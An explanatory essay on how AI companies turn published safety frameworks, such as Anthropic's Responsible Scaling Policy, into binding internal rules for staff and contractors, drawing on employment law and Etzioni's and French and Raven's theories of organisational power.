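# How AI Companies Make Internal Safety Policies Binding on Staff and Contractors

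## What internal safety policies require, and what "binding" means

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable AI models. These are mostly catastrophic risks from chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve frameworks as of December 2025.

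Most of these policies are conditional. The company describes a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and commits to stronger protections, or to a halt, if a model reaches that capability. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) divides the typical framework into four parts: identifying risks, assessing them, mitigating them, and governance, which is how the company makes sure it adheres to the other three.

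Companies write these frameworks for the public, and the subject of nearly every sentence is "we". Particular people have to carry out the commitments, so a company also needs internal policies, the rules it sets for its own people, to assign them the work. These policies can require people to run a test before a set date, keep the model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) out of reach of most staff, get an executive's approval before release, and report any of these steps that were missed.

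Some companies already name the responsible people in the published text. At Amazon, the team that runs the evaluations must report a crossed threshold to the senior vice president over the model team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision on release to the chief scientist. Other companies' policies include provisions that require nothing of anyone. xAI lists steps it "may" take on learning of an imminent threat, including shutting the system down, so an engineer who takes none of them has not breached that provision. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most of them, applied to decisions as large as pausing development.

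### From a published sentence to an engineer's task

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. It includes this commitment: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." A Risk Report publicly describes the dangers of the company's models and the protections around them, and explains whether, and why, the benefits justify the risks.

The scope rules turn this into a deadline. Each report covers every publicly released model as of a "coverage date", which can fall at most 30 days before publication, plus some models that Anthropic uses only internally. If Anthropic publishes a report on July 1, the next one is due by January 1. If that report comes out on January 1, its coverage date can be no earlier than December 2, so it must cover a model released on December 1. For that model, the report must include test results on its capabilities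 and behaviour, the protections in place, and a discussion of how well they work. Some of the results may already exist from the launch, but Anthropic has a month to produce any that don't.

Under the RSP's procedures, "internal subject matter experts" assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues then look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who oversees the RSP, approve the report and decide whether to proceed with development and deployment plans. They share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

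The published chain of responsibility stops at "subject matter experts" and could hardly go further. Inside the company, someone still has to assign each task to a named person, for example a biological-weapons evaluation of a new model due by December 10. Someone must also give that person access to the model and enough computing time, and decide whom to alert if the test falls behind schedule. The RSO is responsible for this, with duties that include overseeing implementation, ensuring sufficient resources and interpreting the policy in doubtful cases.

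An engineer who skips the test has disobeyed a manager, but Anthropic has broken the RSP only if the report then omits something it had to contain or does not appear at all. If a colleague notices and reruns the test, Anthropic avoids the breach, though the engineer has still disobeyed. Anthropic can also miss its commitment when every engineer follows instructions, because nobody told them to run the test.

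Anthropic's planned controls on model weights would also set concrete steps for individual staff. In an October 2024 entry on its page of RSP updates, Anthropic (2026) described a plan, which it labelled non-binding, to give staff only temporary access, and only after they gave a reason, confirmed with a hardware device and obtained another employee's approval. The RSP's reporting duties fall on the company instead. Anthropic commits to maintain a channel for anonymous or named reports of noncompliance, investigate those reports promptly and update the board every quarter, but the RSP does not oblige staff to use the channel.

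Not every sentence in the RSP is a commitment. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a companion document, as public goals and "not hard commitments". It also makes recommendations for the whole industry and expects to meet some of them itself, but it does not commit to following them unilaterally. Anyone who wants to check compliance must first separate the commitments from the other statements. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a reviewer translate the framework into a list of controls and check whether the company has implemented each one. The paper describes a need for this check inside the company as well as outside it, because the people who carry out a framework know far more about what happened than the board, senior management or colleagues on other projects.

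### Four meanings of "binding"

Calling a policy binding can mean that the employer may punish a breach, that a court would enforce the rule as a contract, that a regulator can penalise the company, or just that people obey it. Any one of these can be true without the other three.

A company can have the power to punish staff for breaking a rule that they ignore and that no outside body enforces. In *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations*, Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed managers at 11 ordinary software companies about their rules for using chatbots at work. Two of the companies had found that developers were likely to overlook a policy stored on an intranet or shared drive, and some managers said they had limited control over which tools engineers picked. A US company like these might ban engineers from pasting its source code into outside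 chatbots without having them sign a confidentiality agreement. It could dismiss an engineer who broke the rule, but if engineers kept pasting code anyway, it would have no contract to sue on, and no regulator would have an interest in the company's own code.

A contract can bind people whom the company can no longer discipline. The company can't fire a researcher who signed a confidentiality agreement and has since left, and no regulator enforces the agreement. If the researcher breaks it, the company's remedy is to sue.

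A regulator can penalize a company even when no employee has disobeyed. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (the document in which a developer reports a model's test results), although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company that omitted a model card today could face this fine even if it had simply never assigned the job to anyone and no outside party held a contract with it. The fine applies only to breaches of the particular document that the law covers. Anthropic calls the RSP "voluntary" and deals with California's requirements in separate compliance documents, so a breach of the RSP is not automatically a breach of anything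 the state enforces.

Staff can follow a rule without a formal system to enforce it. Some of the smallest firms that Khojah and colleagues interviewed had no formal policy and trusted their staff, and managers at smaller companies reported that a spoken guideline such as "do not share confidential information" worked well. Most of the interviewees worked in Sweden, where an employer needs objective grounds to dismiss someone, and an informal understanding would be weak grounds. The evidence that staff followed these guidelines is also weak, because it rests on the managers' impressions and nobody checked what the developers typed.

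Companies can also comply with a policy only partly. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP in October 2024, it found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step before answering. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal and lengthened the interval to six months. It was assessing its own compliance, but it disclosed the failures voluntarily, when no outsider could have penalised it for them. The longer interval matters as much as the lapses because it shows that Anthropic could change the deadline it had missed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving one person's view of the February 2026 rewrite, says that Anthropic could always revise the RSP, but acknowledges how easily readers took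 it for "binding ourselves to the mast".

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that AI companies kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. One plausible reason is that outsiders can look for a watermark but see little of a company's internal security. More basically, a policy can fail because it doesn't tell even willing staff what to do. Reviewers for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no procedure at xAI that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

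### Why staff can rarely enforce the policy in return

In the United States, an employer can usually discipline employees under a policy that they could not enforce against the employer, because of at-will employment. Unless the parties agree otherwise, either side may end the job at any time and for any reason the law does not forbid. Forbidden reasons include discrimination and several kinds of retaliation, which means harming someone for raising a concern or refusing to break a rule. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, presumes at-will employment in its Labor Code. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause after a probationary period.

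An at-will employer can dismiss a careless engineer without having a safety policy. A policy gives staff notice of what the company expects, and it makes it easier for the company to show that its stated reason for a dismissal was the real one. An employee who wants to hold the company to the same policy is in a much weaker position, because the employee needs a contract, and employers draft their handbooks to avoid creating one. The usual disclaimer says that the handbook is not a contract, that employment remains at will, and that the company may change the text at any time.

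In many states, however, a judge can find an implied contract in an employer's written policies and conduct, even if nobody signed one. The leading California case is Guz v. Bechtel National, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 2000. John Guz had worked at Bechtel, an engineering company, for more than twenty years when it eliminated his unit and let him go. Bechtel's personnel policy contained an at-will disclaimer. The court held that such a disclaimer is not always decisive, because other company documents may show that the employer meant to limit its freedom to dismiss staff. But it also held that long service, raises and promotions do not by themselves create a right to keep the job, and it observed that most courts applying California law had refused to let an implied understanding override an at-will clause in a signed agreement. The court returned one question to the lower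 court, which was whether Bechtel had failed to follow its own written layoff procedures. In Asmus v. Pacific Bell, decided the same year, the court allowed an employer to end a job-security policy of indefinite length, provided that the policy had been in force for a reasonable time, staff got reasonable notice, and the employer left vested benefits alone.

An engineer who sued Anthropic to make it publish an overdue Risk Report would probably fail. Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary, its board can amend it, and the promise to publish concerns the public's safety rather than the engineer's terms of employment. It is also hard to say what the engineer lost. The engineer would have a better, though still uncertain, argument under the RSP's promises about how the company treats its people, which look more like the layoff procedures in Guz. Anthropic promises to protect those who report noncompliance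 from retaliation, and not to impose non-disparagement terms (promises not to criticise the company) that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

This does not apply to every AI company. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and British employers must have a fair reason, and follow a fair procedure, to dismiss an employee who has served the qualifying period. A clear written policy matters more to employers there because they may have to justify a dismissal before a tribunal.

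### The 2024 grading rubric

If legal force is this lopsided, management has to do most of the work of getting people to comply. Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, made an early attempt to list what that takes. Their rubric has seven criteria and 21 indicators. Graders mark a company's framework from A to F on each criterion, where a C means the company's effort falls just short of what the stakes require. Two of the criteria bear directly on enforcement. Compliance is how likely the company is to keep its commitments, and empowerment is whether the people who carry out the framework are in a position to do so. The table lists the six indicators for these criteria beside the matching terms of RSP 3.4.

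| Indicator | What graders ask | Nearest term in RSP 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership (compliance) | Is it clear who is responsible for implementation? | The RSO is responsible overall; unnamed experts draft the reports |
| Incentives (compliance) | Do rewards and penalties favour compliance? | "Corrective action" after a substantiated report; no stated rewards or penalties |
| Monitoring (compliance) | Does the company check that people keep the commitments? | A reporting channel, regular internal reviews and a roughly annual outside review of procedure |
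| Oversight (compliance) | Does a specific person or team supervise implementation? | The RSO; the board receives quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance |
| Access to resources (empowerment) | Do implementers have the time, money, training and information they need? | The RSO oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources" |
| Autonomy (empowerment) | Can people with competing interests, such as the product team, interfere? | Protection from retaliation for those who report; no stated protection for evaluators against product teams |

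Anthropic is strong on ownership but has an obvious gap on incentives. Its oversight arrangements conflict with Alaga and colleagues' recommendation that the people who oversee a framework be separate from those who implement it. The RSO implements the RSP, interprets it, approves decisions under it and by default hears complaints about it. Anthropic partly offsets this by letting staff report to an executive outside the RSO's chain of command and by sending complaints about the RSO to at least one board member.

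The rubric has weaknesses that its authors acknowledge. Many indicators are hard to measure objectively, all seven criteria count equally, and there are no example commitments for a company to copy. They proposed applying it through surveys, structured rounds of expert judgement, and audits with access to confidential information. The grades printed in the paper are only samples.

The two main later efforts to grade frameworks do not use this proposal. Stelling and colleagues list it among the proposals that were published without being applied, and they score frameworks on 65 criteria of their own, derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts grades frameworks under SaferAI's four headings: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and risk governance.

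Parts of the 2024 list survive under governance in the study by Stelling and colleagues. It checks for an executive risk officer, which is close to ownership and oversight. The median score there is 0%, while Anthropic scores 75% under an earlier version of the RSP. Seven of the twelve companies also score 0% on involving internal auditors. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a firm with good habits and a sparse document would score badly. The study's governance headings include decision-making, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency, but none is for individual employees' incentives, which Alaga and colleagues had made a separate indicator.

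## Etzioni's three kinds of power, applied to an AI company's tools

Graders who use Alaga and colleagues' rubric ask whether a company's rewards and penalties favour compliance, but the rubric does not distinguish between kinds of reward or penalty. A bonus, praise from the chief scientist and a locked server room can all keep an engineer from breaking the same rule, but they can leave the engineer with very different feelings about the company. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni built a theory of organisations around this difference in *A Comparative Analysis of Complex Organizations* (1961, revised 1975), which compares prisons, factories, churches and other organisations by how they control the people in their lower ranks.

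In everyday business language, compliance means that conduct matches a rule. Etzioni defines it as following a directive that someone else's power supports, together with the person's attitude, good or bad, to that power. By "supports" he means that the powerful party controls rewards and deprivations and arranges them so that people gain by following the directive and lose by ignoring it. Suppose two engineers both finish a biological-weapons evaluation on time, one because the test might prevent a disaster and the other to keep a bonus. They comply in different ways, and only the first has a reason to run the test after the bonus ends.

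Etzioni sorts power by the means the powerful party uses. Coercive power is the use or threat of physical sanctions, such as pain, injury, death, restricted movement and forcible control over needs like food and comfort. Remunerative power is control over material resources, including wages, commissions, fringe benefits, services and goods. Normative power works through symbolic rewards and deprivations, such as esteem, prestige, ritual and acceptance, so it covers shaming people as well as inspiring them. Etzioni thought "persuasive" or "manipulative" would be a more eloquent name for normative power and avoided those words only because of their negative overtones.

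Etzioni divides normative power into two kinds. Pure normative power is the power of leaders to give esteem and prestige to those below them. Social power is the power of equals to give or withhold acceptance among themselves. An organisation can use social power only by influencing the group, as when a teacher turns a class against a disruptive child. An AI company uses pure normative power when its chief executive praises an evaluation team in front of the whole staff. Circulating a list of teams with overdue tests is an attempt to use social power, and it fails if the other teams don't care.

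A tool's class depends on its effect on the person. In his part of Pitts and Etzioni's encyclopedia entry *Social Control*, Etzioni counts money as a material reward because people respond to it much as they respond to goods, even though money is strictly a symbol. He counts the threat of a whip as physical for the same reason. An object given as a mark of prestige counts as normative. On this reasoning, a glass trophy for the year's best safety work is normative and a $50,000 prize is mostly remunerative, even if the company presents both at the same ceremony.

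### The matching pairs

Etzioni calls a person's attitude to the power over them "involvement" and places it on a single scale. At one end is alienated involvement, the intense hostility he finds among prisoners. At the other is moral involvement, which he finds in parishioners and devoted party members. Calculative involvement lies between them and covers mild feelings, positive or negative, such as those usual among merchants who trade with each other regularly.

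A person's involvement depends on whether a directive seems legitimate and whether it fits what the person wants anyway. Involvement is positive when both hold, negative when neither does and intermediate when only one does. Etzioni would expect intermediate involvement from a researcher who accepts that the security team has the right to restrict access to model weights but resents losing an hour a day to approvals. He treats legitimacy as separate from the kind of power because people can regard any of the three kinds as legitimate, although they are most likely to accept normative power and least likely to accept coercion.

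Three kinds of power and three kinds of involvement make nine combinations. Etzioni argues that three of these are more common than the others because they work better: coercive power with alienated people, remunerative power with calculating people and normative power with morally committed people. He reasons that appeals to duty have little effect on people who are only mildly attached to an organisation, and less on people who hate it. Pay is partly wasted on hostile people, who may disobey anyway, and on committed people, who would have worked as well for symbolic rewards. Coercion may be the only thing that works on deeply alienated people, but coercing committed people damages morale, recruitment and communication.

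From this, Etzioni predicts that organisations, because they are under pressure to be effective, will drift towards the matching pairs and resist being pushed away from them, as far as their surroundings allow. They can change the kind of power they use, as a school does when it gives up corporal punishment and relies on its teachers' leadership. They can also change their members' involvement by recruiting different people or training the ones they have. Mismatches persist because an organisation only partly controls its power and its members' involvement. It may lack the money or legal permission for the power it needs, and its members arrive with their own values, personalities and outside loyalties.

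The prediction is hard to test because Etzioni also holds that each kind of power tends to produce the involvement that matches it. Matching pairs would therefore be common even if they had no advantage. He notes that coercing committed people is likely to alienate them, which creates a match. A company that began threatening its most dedicated safety researchers could end up with a matching pair and much worse safety work. The proviso about surroundings also makes the prediction harder to test, because anyone defending the theory can blame a lasting mismatch on the environment.

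Etzioni also makes a claim that bears more directly on the choice of tools. He argues that two kinds of power tend to neutralise each other when an organisation emphasises both at once with the same people. His evidence on money and ideals comes from Robert Merton's study of a wartime drive in which Kate Smith sold war bonds with purely patriotic appeals. Merton asked 978 people whether it was a good idea to give gifts to people who bought bonds. Half opposed such gifts in principle, and many of the rest approved of them only for "other people". These answers show what people thought was proper, but they don't show that gifts would have reduced sales.

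Etzioni also gives the opposite argument. A trade union that controls its members' social lives as well as their wages probably has more total power than one that controls only wages, even if the two kinds of control partly interfere with each other. A church has more power over a priest, whom it pays, than over a parishioner. He concludes that organisations tend to specialise in one kind of power, but that how strongly they do so, and why, remains unsettled.

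### Where an AI company fits

Etzioni classes factories, banks and insurance companies as mainly remunerative, and universities, churches and political movements as mainly normative. An AI company has features of both groups. It pays wages and sells a product, but much of its work is research, and some of its staff joined because of their views on the technology's dangers. According to Arzenšek's *Pokušaj izvođenja teorije organizacije jugoslavenskog poduzeća*, a Croatian-language article on Yugoslav firms, Etzioni holds that a business can rely on normative power in certain kinds of work, such as research and art, and in crises, as when volunteer boats helped evacuate the British army from Dunkirk. People feel too little about routine peacetime production for moral appeals to sustain it.

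That gives some reason to expect normative power to work on a researcher looking for dangerous capabilities, and less reason to expect it to work on someone who labels thousands of chatbot answers in hour-long sessions. Etzioni meant the theory for comparing groups of people and the controls on them, as here, and a company can use it without deciding what type of organisation it is as a whole.

Etzioni adds in his encyclopedia entry that when a rule reaches beyond the workplace, an organisation has to rely mainly on its members' commitment to the rule, because it cannot observe what they do at home. A ban on discussing unreleased models at parties is such a rule, but a company can use any of the three kinds of power to enforce a ban on copying files from its own servers.

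A small share of members usually commits a large share of the breaches, so Etzioni also argues that slightly stricter hiring can disproportionately reduce the need for control. This argument works well for late paperwork and overlooked tests, where the total number of lapses matters. It is weaker for theft of model weights, since a single thief among thousands of carefully chosen employees would be enough.

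### French and Raven, and Vedung

People often confuse Etzioni's terms with those of the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven. *The Bases of Social Power* (1959) analyses the influence of one person or group on another person in terms of what the person being influenced believes about the influencer. Reward power comes from the belief that the influencer can provide rewards, and coercive power from the belief that the influencer can punish. Legitimate power comes from a felt obligation to obey, referent power from identifying with the influencer, and expert power from a belief in the influencer's special knowledge.

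The word "coercive" has a much wider meaning here than in Etzioni's work. Any punishment will do, and the example French and Raven give is a factory's ability to fire a worker who produces too little. They also define the strength of coercive power:

strength = size of the punishment × (chance of punishment for disobeying − chance of punishment for obeying)

Suppose an engineer who skips a required test has a 30% chance of being caught and losing $10,000. If running the test also carries a 10% chance of losing $10,000, because it delays a launch and annoys a product manager, the threat gives the engineer a net incentive of $10,000 × (0.3 − 0.1), or $2,000, to run it. If the risk from running the test rises to 30%, that incentive falls to zero, even though the company has not reduced its penalty or monitoring.

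French and Raven also ask whether conduct lasts when nobody is watching, which Etzioni's classification doesn't directly measure. They imagine three workers who each raise their output from 100 pieces a day to 115 when a supervisor orders more. When the supervisor leaves for a week, worker A drops back to 100, while B and C drop to 110. All 15 of A's extra pieces depended on the supervisor, but only five of B's and five of C's did. When the supervisor leaves again a month later, B drops to 110, but C stays at 115 because C now feels obliged to follow the order. A company could make a similar comparison among its staff, for example by counting the optional fields they fill in on safety reports before and after it stops reviewing the reports.

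The five bases also distinguish sources of influence that Etzioni groups together as normative power. An engineer might stop using a personal laptop for work because the head of security has the right to forbid it, because the engineer admires the head of security, or because the head of security knows how attackers get in. The last case hardly fits Etzioni's scheme, since the engineer gains no esteem or acceptance from believing an expert.

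The political scientist Evert Vedung adapted Etzioni's three kinds of power to governments. In *Carrots, Sticks and Sermons* (1998), he criticises schemes that divide all policy tools into penalties and incentives. A tobacco tax takes money from smokers who have broken no rule, so he thinks it odd to class the tax as a punishment. He prefers three classes: regulation (sticks), economic means (carrots) and information (sermons). His economic class includes taking money away as well as giving it.

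Vedung and Etzioni treat rules differently. Vedung would call a company's ban on pasting source code into outside chatbots a stick, because it tells people what they may not do. Etzioni would ask what backs up the ban, which could be lost pay, the disapproval of colleagues or very little. His question suits internal policies better, since they all consist of rules, and calling every rule a stick would not help anyone choose between them. Neither scheme has an obvious place for behavioural tools such as nudges, which steer people through the way a choice is set out, as when a company makes the secure storage folder the default. Olejniczak and colleagues (2025) propose extending Vedung's scheme to include such tools.

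### Is dismissal coercive?

Dismissal is not coercive power in Etzioni's strict sense, because the dismissed engineer is neither physically harmed nor confined. The engineer loses a salary, perhaps some shares, and a place among colleagues. The lost pay is a material deprivation and the lost standing is a symbolic one, so dismissal combines remunerative and normative power. Lunenburg (2012), in *Compliance Theory and Organizational Effectiveness*, a short guide to the theory for school administrators, likewise lists job security among the material rewards that businesses offer.

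Many writers disagree, including some who use Etzioni's theory. Chen, Ramamurthy and Wen (2012), in *Organizations' Information Security Policy Compliance*, classify punishment of staff for security breaches as coercive control and rewards as remunerative control. Their usage is close to French and Raven's and reflects how being fired feels. Someone with a mortgage and no other job offer may find the threat of dismissal as frightening as a physical threat, and Etzioni himself classifies means of control by their effect.

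The strict sense is still more useful for a company, because it shows how little physical power an employer has. Etzioni points out that an organisation needs society's permission to use coercion and that states guard their monopoly of it. An AI company may lock people out, have a guard escort a dismissed employee to the door and call the police about a theft. Unlike a prison, it may not lock people in, so it can't detain an engineer until the engineer finishes a test. Nearly all the force behind its rules belongs to the state. This matters most for an employee whose right to live in the country depends on the job. The company only ends the employment, but officials may then remove the person by force, so the threat of dismissal is partly coercive for that employee.

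How dismissal is classified also affects what the theory predicts. If dismissal were coercive, Etzioni would expect the threat of it to produce hostility. If it is mainly remunerative, he would expect staff to weigh what they would lose, which might be little for an engineer with an offer from a rival company. French and Raven similarly argue that people want to escape from someone who threatens them, so a threat works only if something stops them from leaving. A prison has walls, but some employees could leave by choice, so the threat of dismissal works on them only if the job offers something they would be sorry to lose.

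### Reprimands and locked files

A public reprimand seems normative at first, since it takes away esteem without using physical force or taking money. It becomes partly remunerative once a manager puts it in a personnel file that a promotion committee will read. *Mechanisms of Social Control*, a later restatement of French and Raven's scheme, would class some reprimands as coercive. French and Raven originally considered only tangible threats, such as firing and fines, but later accepted that disapproval can also coerce when it comes from someone the target values highly. This condition is useful for Etzioni's scheme too, because a reprimand from a manager whom nobody respects doesn't lower others' esteem for the engineer and may even raise it.

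Colleagues can also punish someone for doing what the company wants. French and Raven describe a clothes presser whose output rose above her group's average. Her co-workers turned on her and her output levelled off, then rose to new highs once she moved away from them. French and Raven treat this as coercive power. In Etzioni's terms it is social power, the form of normative power that equals hold, and here it worked against management. Colleagues could treat a researcher the same way for delaying a popular launch by insisting on one more test.

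Access controls are harder to classify. Etzioni defines power as the ability to induce or influence someone to carry out a directive, but an engineer who cannot open a file has not carried out anything, and the file stays closed whatever the engineer's motives. Etzioni does name the lock, along with the whip, as a typical physical means of control, and he includes restriction of movement in his definition of coercion, so a locked server-room door counts as mildly coercive. A software permission removes an option without physically restraining anyone, so it seems better to place it outside the three kinds than to stretch the word "physical" to cover it.

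Etzioni's theory is still relevant to such permissions, because staff form an attitude to a restriction even when they have no choice about it. They may think it sensible, or take it as a sign that the company distrusts them. Permissions are also rarely used alone. Anthropic's 2024 plan for model weights, for example, relied on a colleague's approval as well. The colleague can refuse, and asking without a good reason could be embarrassing, so the plan adds social power to a technical limit.

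The table applies the strict definitions to thirteen tools that an AI company could use. "Mixed" marks a tool that combines kinds of power.

| Tool | What it does to the person | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' talks about the company's mission | Appeal to duty and shared purpose | Normative |
| Review of safety tests by colleagues | Puts their respect at stake | Normative (social) |
| Public reprimand that goes on file | Lowers standing and chances of promotion | Mixed: normative and remunerative |
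| Bonus for completing required tests | Pays money | Remunerative |
| Promotion that depends on following policy | Raises pay and rank | Mixed: remunerative and normative |
| Computing time released only after a safety review | Grants a resource on a condition | Remunerative |
| Dismissal | Ends pay and membership of the group | Mixed: remunerative and normative |
| Ending a vendor's contract | Cuts off the vendor's income | Remunerative |
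| Locked server room | Stops the person at the door | Coercive |
| Software permission on model weights | Removes the option | Outside the scheme, closest to coercive |
| Confidential reporting channel | Makes it likelier that the company learns of a breach | None alone, but strengthens other tools |
| Lawsuit over leaked secrets | Threatens damages and court orders that the state can enforce | Mixed: remunerative and coercive |
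| Report to the police about stolen weights | Exposes the person to arrest | Coercive, through the state |

The condition attached to the computing time is essential. Etzioni argues that rewards control people only if the organisation gives them for the conduct it wants and withholds them otherwise. A guaranteed budget lets a safety team do its job, but it gives nobody a reason to follow a rule. A product team with guaranteed computing time would lose its reason to finish its safety review first.

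### Tests of the theory

Researchers have tested parts of Etzioni's theory, mostly with questionnaires. Hornung (2010), in *Alienation matters*, tested Etzioni's account of involvement on 172 hospital workers. Hornung measured moral, calculating and alienated commitment with separate scales from an existing questionnaire, and asked the workers how fair they found the distribution of rewards and the procedures behind it. The three kinds of commitment were statistically distinct, and the two kinds of fairness affected them differently. Supervisors rated how much each worker helped others and the organisation. When Hornung considered all three kinds of commitment together, only alienation had a significant effect on these ratings, and it was negative.

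The study supports Etzioni's categories but casts some doubt on his placing them along a single line. If the three are separate dimensions, a person can be both devoted to a company's mission and closely interested in its share price, and a manager can appeal to both motives. The finding on alienation also suggests that a company may gain more from not antagonising its staff than from inspiring them. It is uncertain how far either result applies to safety rules, since helping colleagues differs from following a rule that slows one's own work.

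Thomas, Kreps and Cage (1975) ran a larger test of the claim that coercion alienates people in *The Application of Compliance Theory to the Study of Juvenile Delinquency*. They approached 966 pupils, mostly aged about 15 or 16, at three high schools in one metropolitan area in the south-eastern United States, and 923 returned usable questionnaires. They argued that schools present themselves as normative but rely on coercion, because the law compels pupils to attend and teachers must keep order. Alienation was relatively high, and more alienated pupils were more likely to respond in ways that undermined the school's aims and to be involved in delinquency.

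However, Thomas and colleagues asked pupils how powerless they felt at school and did not measure coercion. Because the three schools were organised so similarly, the researchers could not check whether more coercion went with more alienation. Powerlessness may be the more relevant measure for a company. Unlike pupils, engineers can quit, but they can feel just as unable to influence the rules they work under.

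Two studies of information security are the closest to the subject of internal policies. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Ensuring employees' information security policy compliance by carrot and stick*, surveyed 310 employees of Chinese organisations that had formal security policies. Employees who expected punishment for breaches complied more, while expecting a reward made no significant difference overall. Both expectations had stronger effects on employees with little commitment to their organisation. This roughly fits Etzioni's argument about waste, since committed people need material reasons less. Chen and colleagues, who ran a web-based field experiment with working adults, favoured rewards more and suggested them as an alternative where punishment fails to prevent violations. They also found that punishment and reward interact, so a company cannot estimate the effect of one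 without knowing the other.

### Workplaces that mix all three

Etzioni says that most organisations use all three kinds of power but that most rely mainly on one, so his theory of matching pairs can still apply to workplaces that mix them. He calls those that rely equally on two kinds "dual organisations", and they appear alongside normative organisations in a chapter title of the 1975 edition. His examples include combat armies and some trade unions. He argues that they avoid neutralisation by keeping the two kinds of power separate.

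Arzenšek describes two ways to keep the kinds of power separate. A union can separate them in time, by appealing to its members' self-interest in ordinary years and to their loyalty before and during a strike. An organisation can also give each kind of power to a different unit. From 1919 onwards, Soviet factory managers increasingly handled administration and economic control, while the trade unions took over stirring up enthusiasm.

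An AI company could copy either method. It could explain the reasons for a rule in training and penalise staff only after a breach, or let research leaders make the case for safety while a separate office investigates violations. Neither method fully separates persuasion from penalties, because the same engineer is subject to both, and the separation is weaker still where one executive does both jobs. Etzioni's reply also makes the theory harder to refute. Most organisations have separate departments, so a defender can explain a successful mixture by pointing to some separation between its parts.

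Arzenšek's own data also show that an organisation's account of its members' motives may be wrong. Yugoslav firms officially had two goals, economic success and workers' self-management, and the second should have called for moral involvement. In a 1969 survey, 2,114 employees of 15 firms ranked six things they wanted from their work. Good pay came first in every firm, with average ranks between 1.46 and 2.69, and taking part in self-management came last, between 4.37 and 5.44. Even top managers put self-management last. Arzenšek concluded that the employees were mainly calculating, despite the official ideology. An AI company that describes its staff as united by a mission could run the same kind of survey before relying on the mission to enforce a rule.

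Etzioni's focus on the lower ranks also limits the theory. He chose them because their compliance is the hardest to secure and varies most between organisations. He counts as a member anyone with a high degree of involvement, subordination or required work, whatever their legal status, so a contractor who tests models every day would count but an ordinary customer would not. He says much less about people at the top. He observes that organisations tend to use their least alienating means on senior members, and that researchers know far less about how these members are controlled, although he considers their control at least as important. Many engineers in an AI company are well paid and hard to replace, which puts them closer to his higher ranks than to the factory workers he had in mind.

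## Shared values, legitimacy and peer pressure

Threats have little effect on engineers who could join a rival next month, so an AI company has good reason to use normative power on them. It can start in hiring, by asking applicants why they worry about AI and turning away those who don't. The people it hires are then more likely to share the aims of the safety rules already, which leaves the company less persuading to do later, although applicants can usually guess which answer the recruiter wants.

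Training connects this general concern to specific rules. For example, a new engineer might find it a nuisance that nobody may open the model weights without a colleague's approval, until a trainer explains that a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. The engineer can then apply the same reasoning to a case the rule doesn't mention, such as a debugging tool that writes pieces of the weights to an unprotected log.

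New staff also watch what their leaders give up for the mission. In its 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it had chosen not to develop image and video generators so it could direct its computing power to research and safety. Its seven co-founders pledged 80% of their personal shares to charitable causes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Such sacrifices are more convincing than a speech. But Anthropic wrote the filing for investors, and an engineer would learn more from seeing an executive wait for the same approval as everyone else.

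Open debate gives staff a chance to change a rule before they have to follow it. In the summer of 2026, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted an outsider's proposal in an internal chat channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist. The proposal was that companies should avoid AI designs that hide more of a model's reasoning from people. Such debate depends on staff feeling safe, and that can change quickly. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that after OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two others, one of the three said colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns. The company says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns.

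Wanting colleagues' respect influences how staff behave throughout the workday, at no cost to the company, but the company doesn't control what earns that respect. If the most admired engineers look down on shortcuts, newcomers will avoid them, but if the admiration goes to whoever ships fastest, peer pressure works against the safety rules.

### Agreement, authority and disapproval

An engineer who follows a rule for normative reasons may agree with its aim, accept that its maker had the right to set it, or fear colleagues' disapproval if they break it. These motives usually lead to the same conduct. The table uses the rule about approval for opening model weights to show where they are likely to lead to different conduct.

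| Why the engineer follows the rule | The rule seems pointless in this case | Nobody would find out | Management relaxes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with its aim | May skip the approval | Asks for approval | May object, or keep to the old rule |
| Accepts the rule-maker's authority | Asks for approval | Asks for approval | Follows the relaxed rule |
| Fears colleagues' disapproval | Asks if colleagues would mind | May skip the approval | Does what colleagues do |

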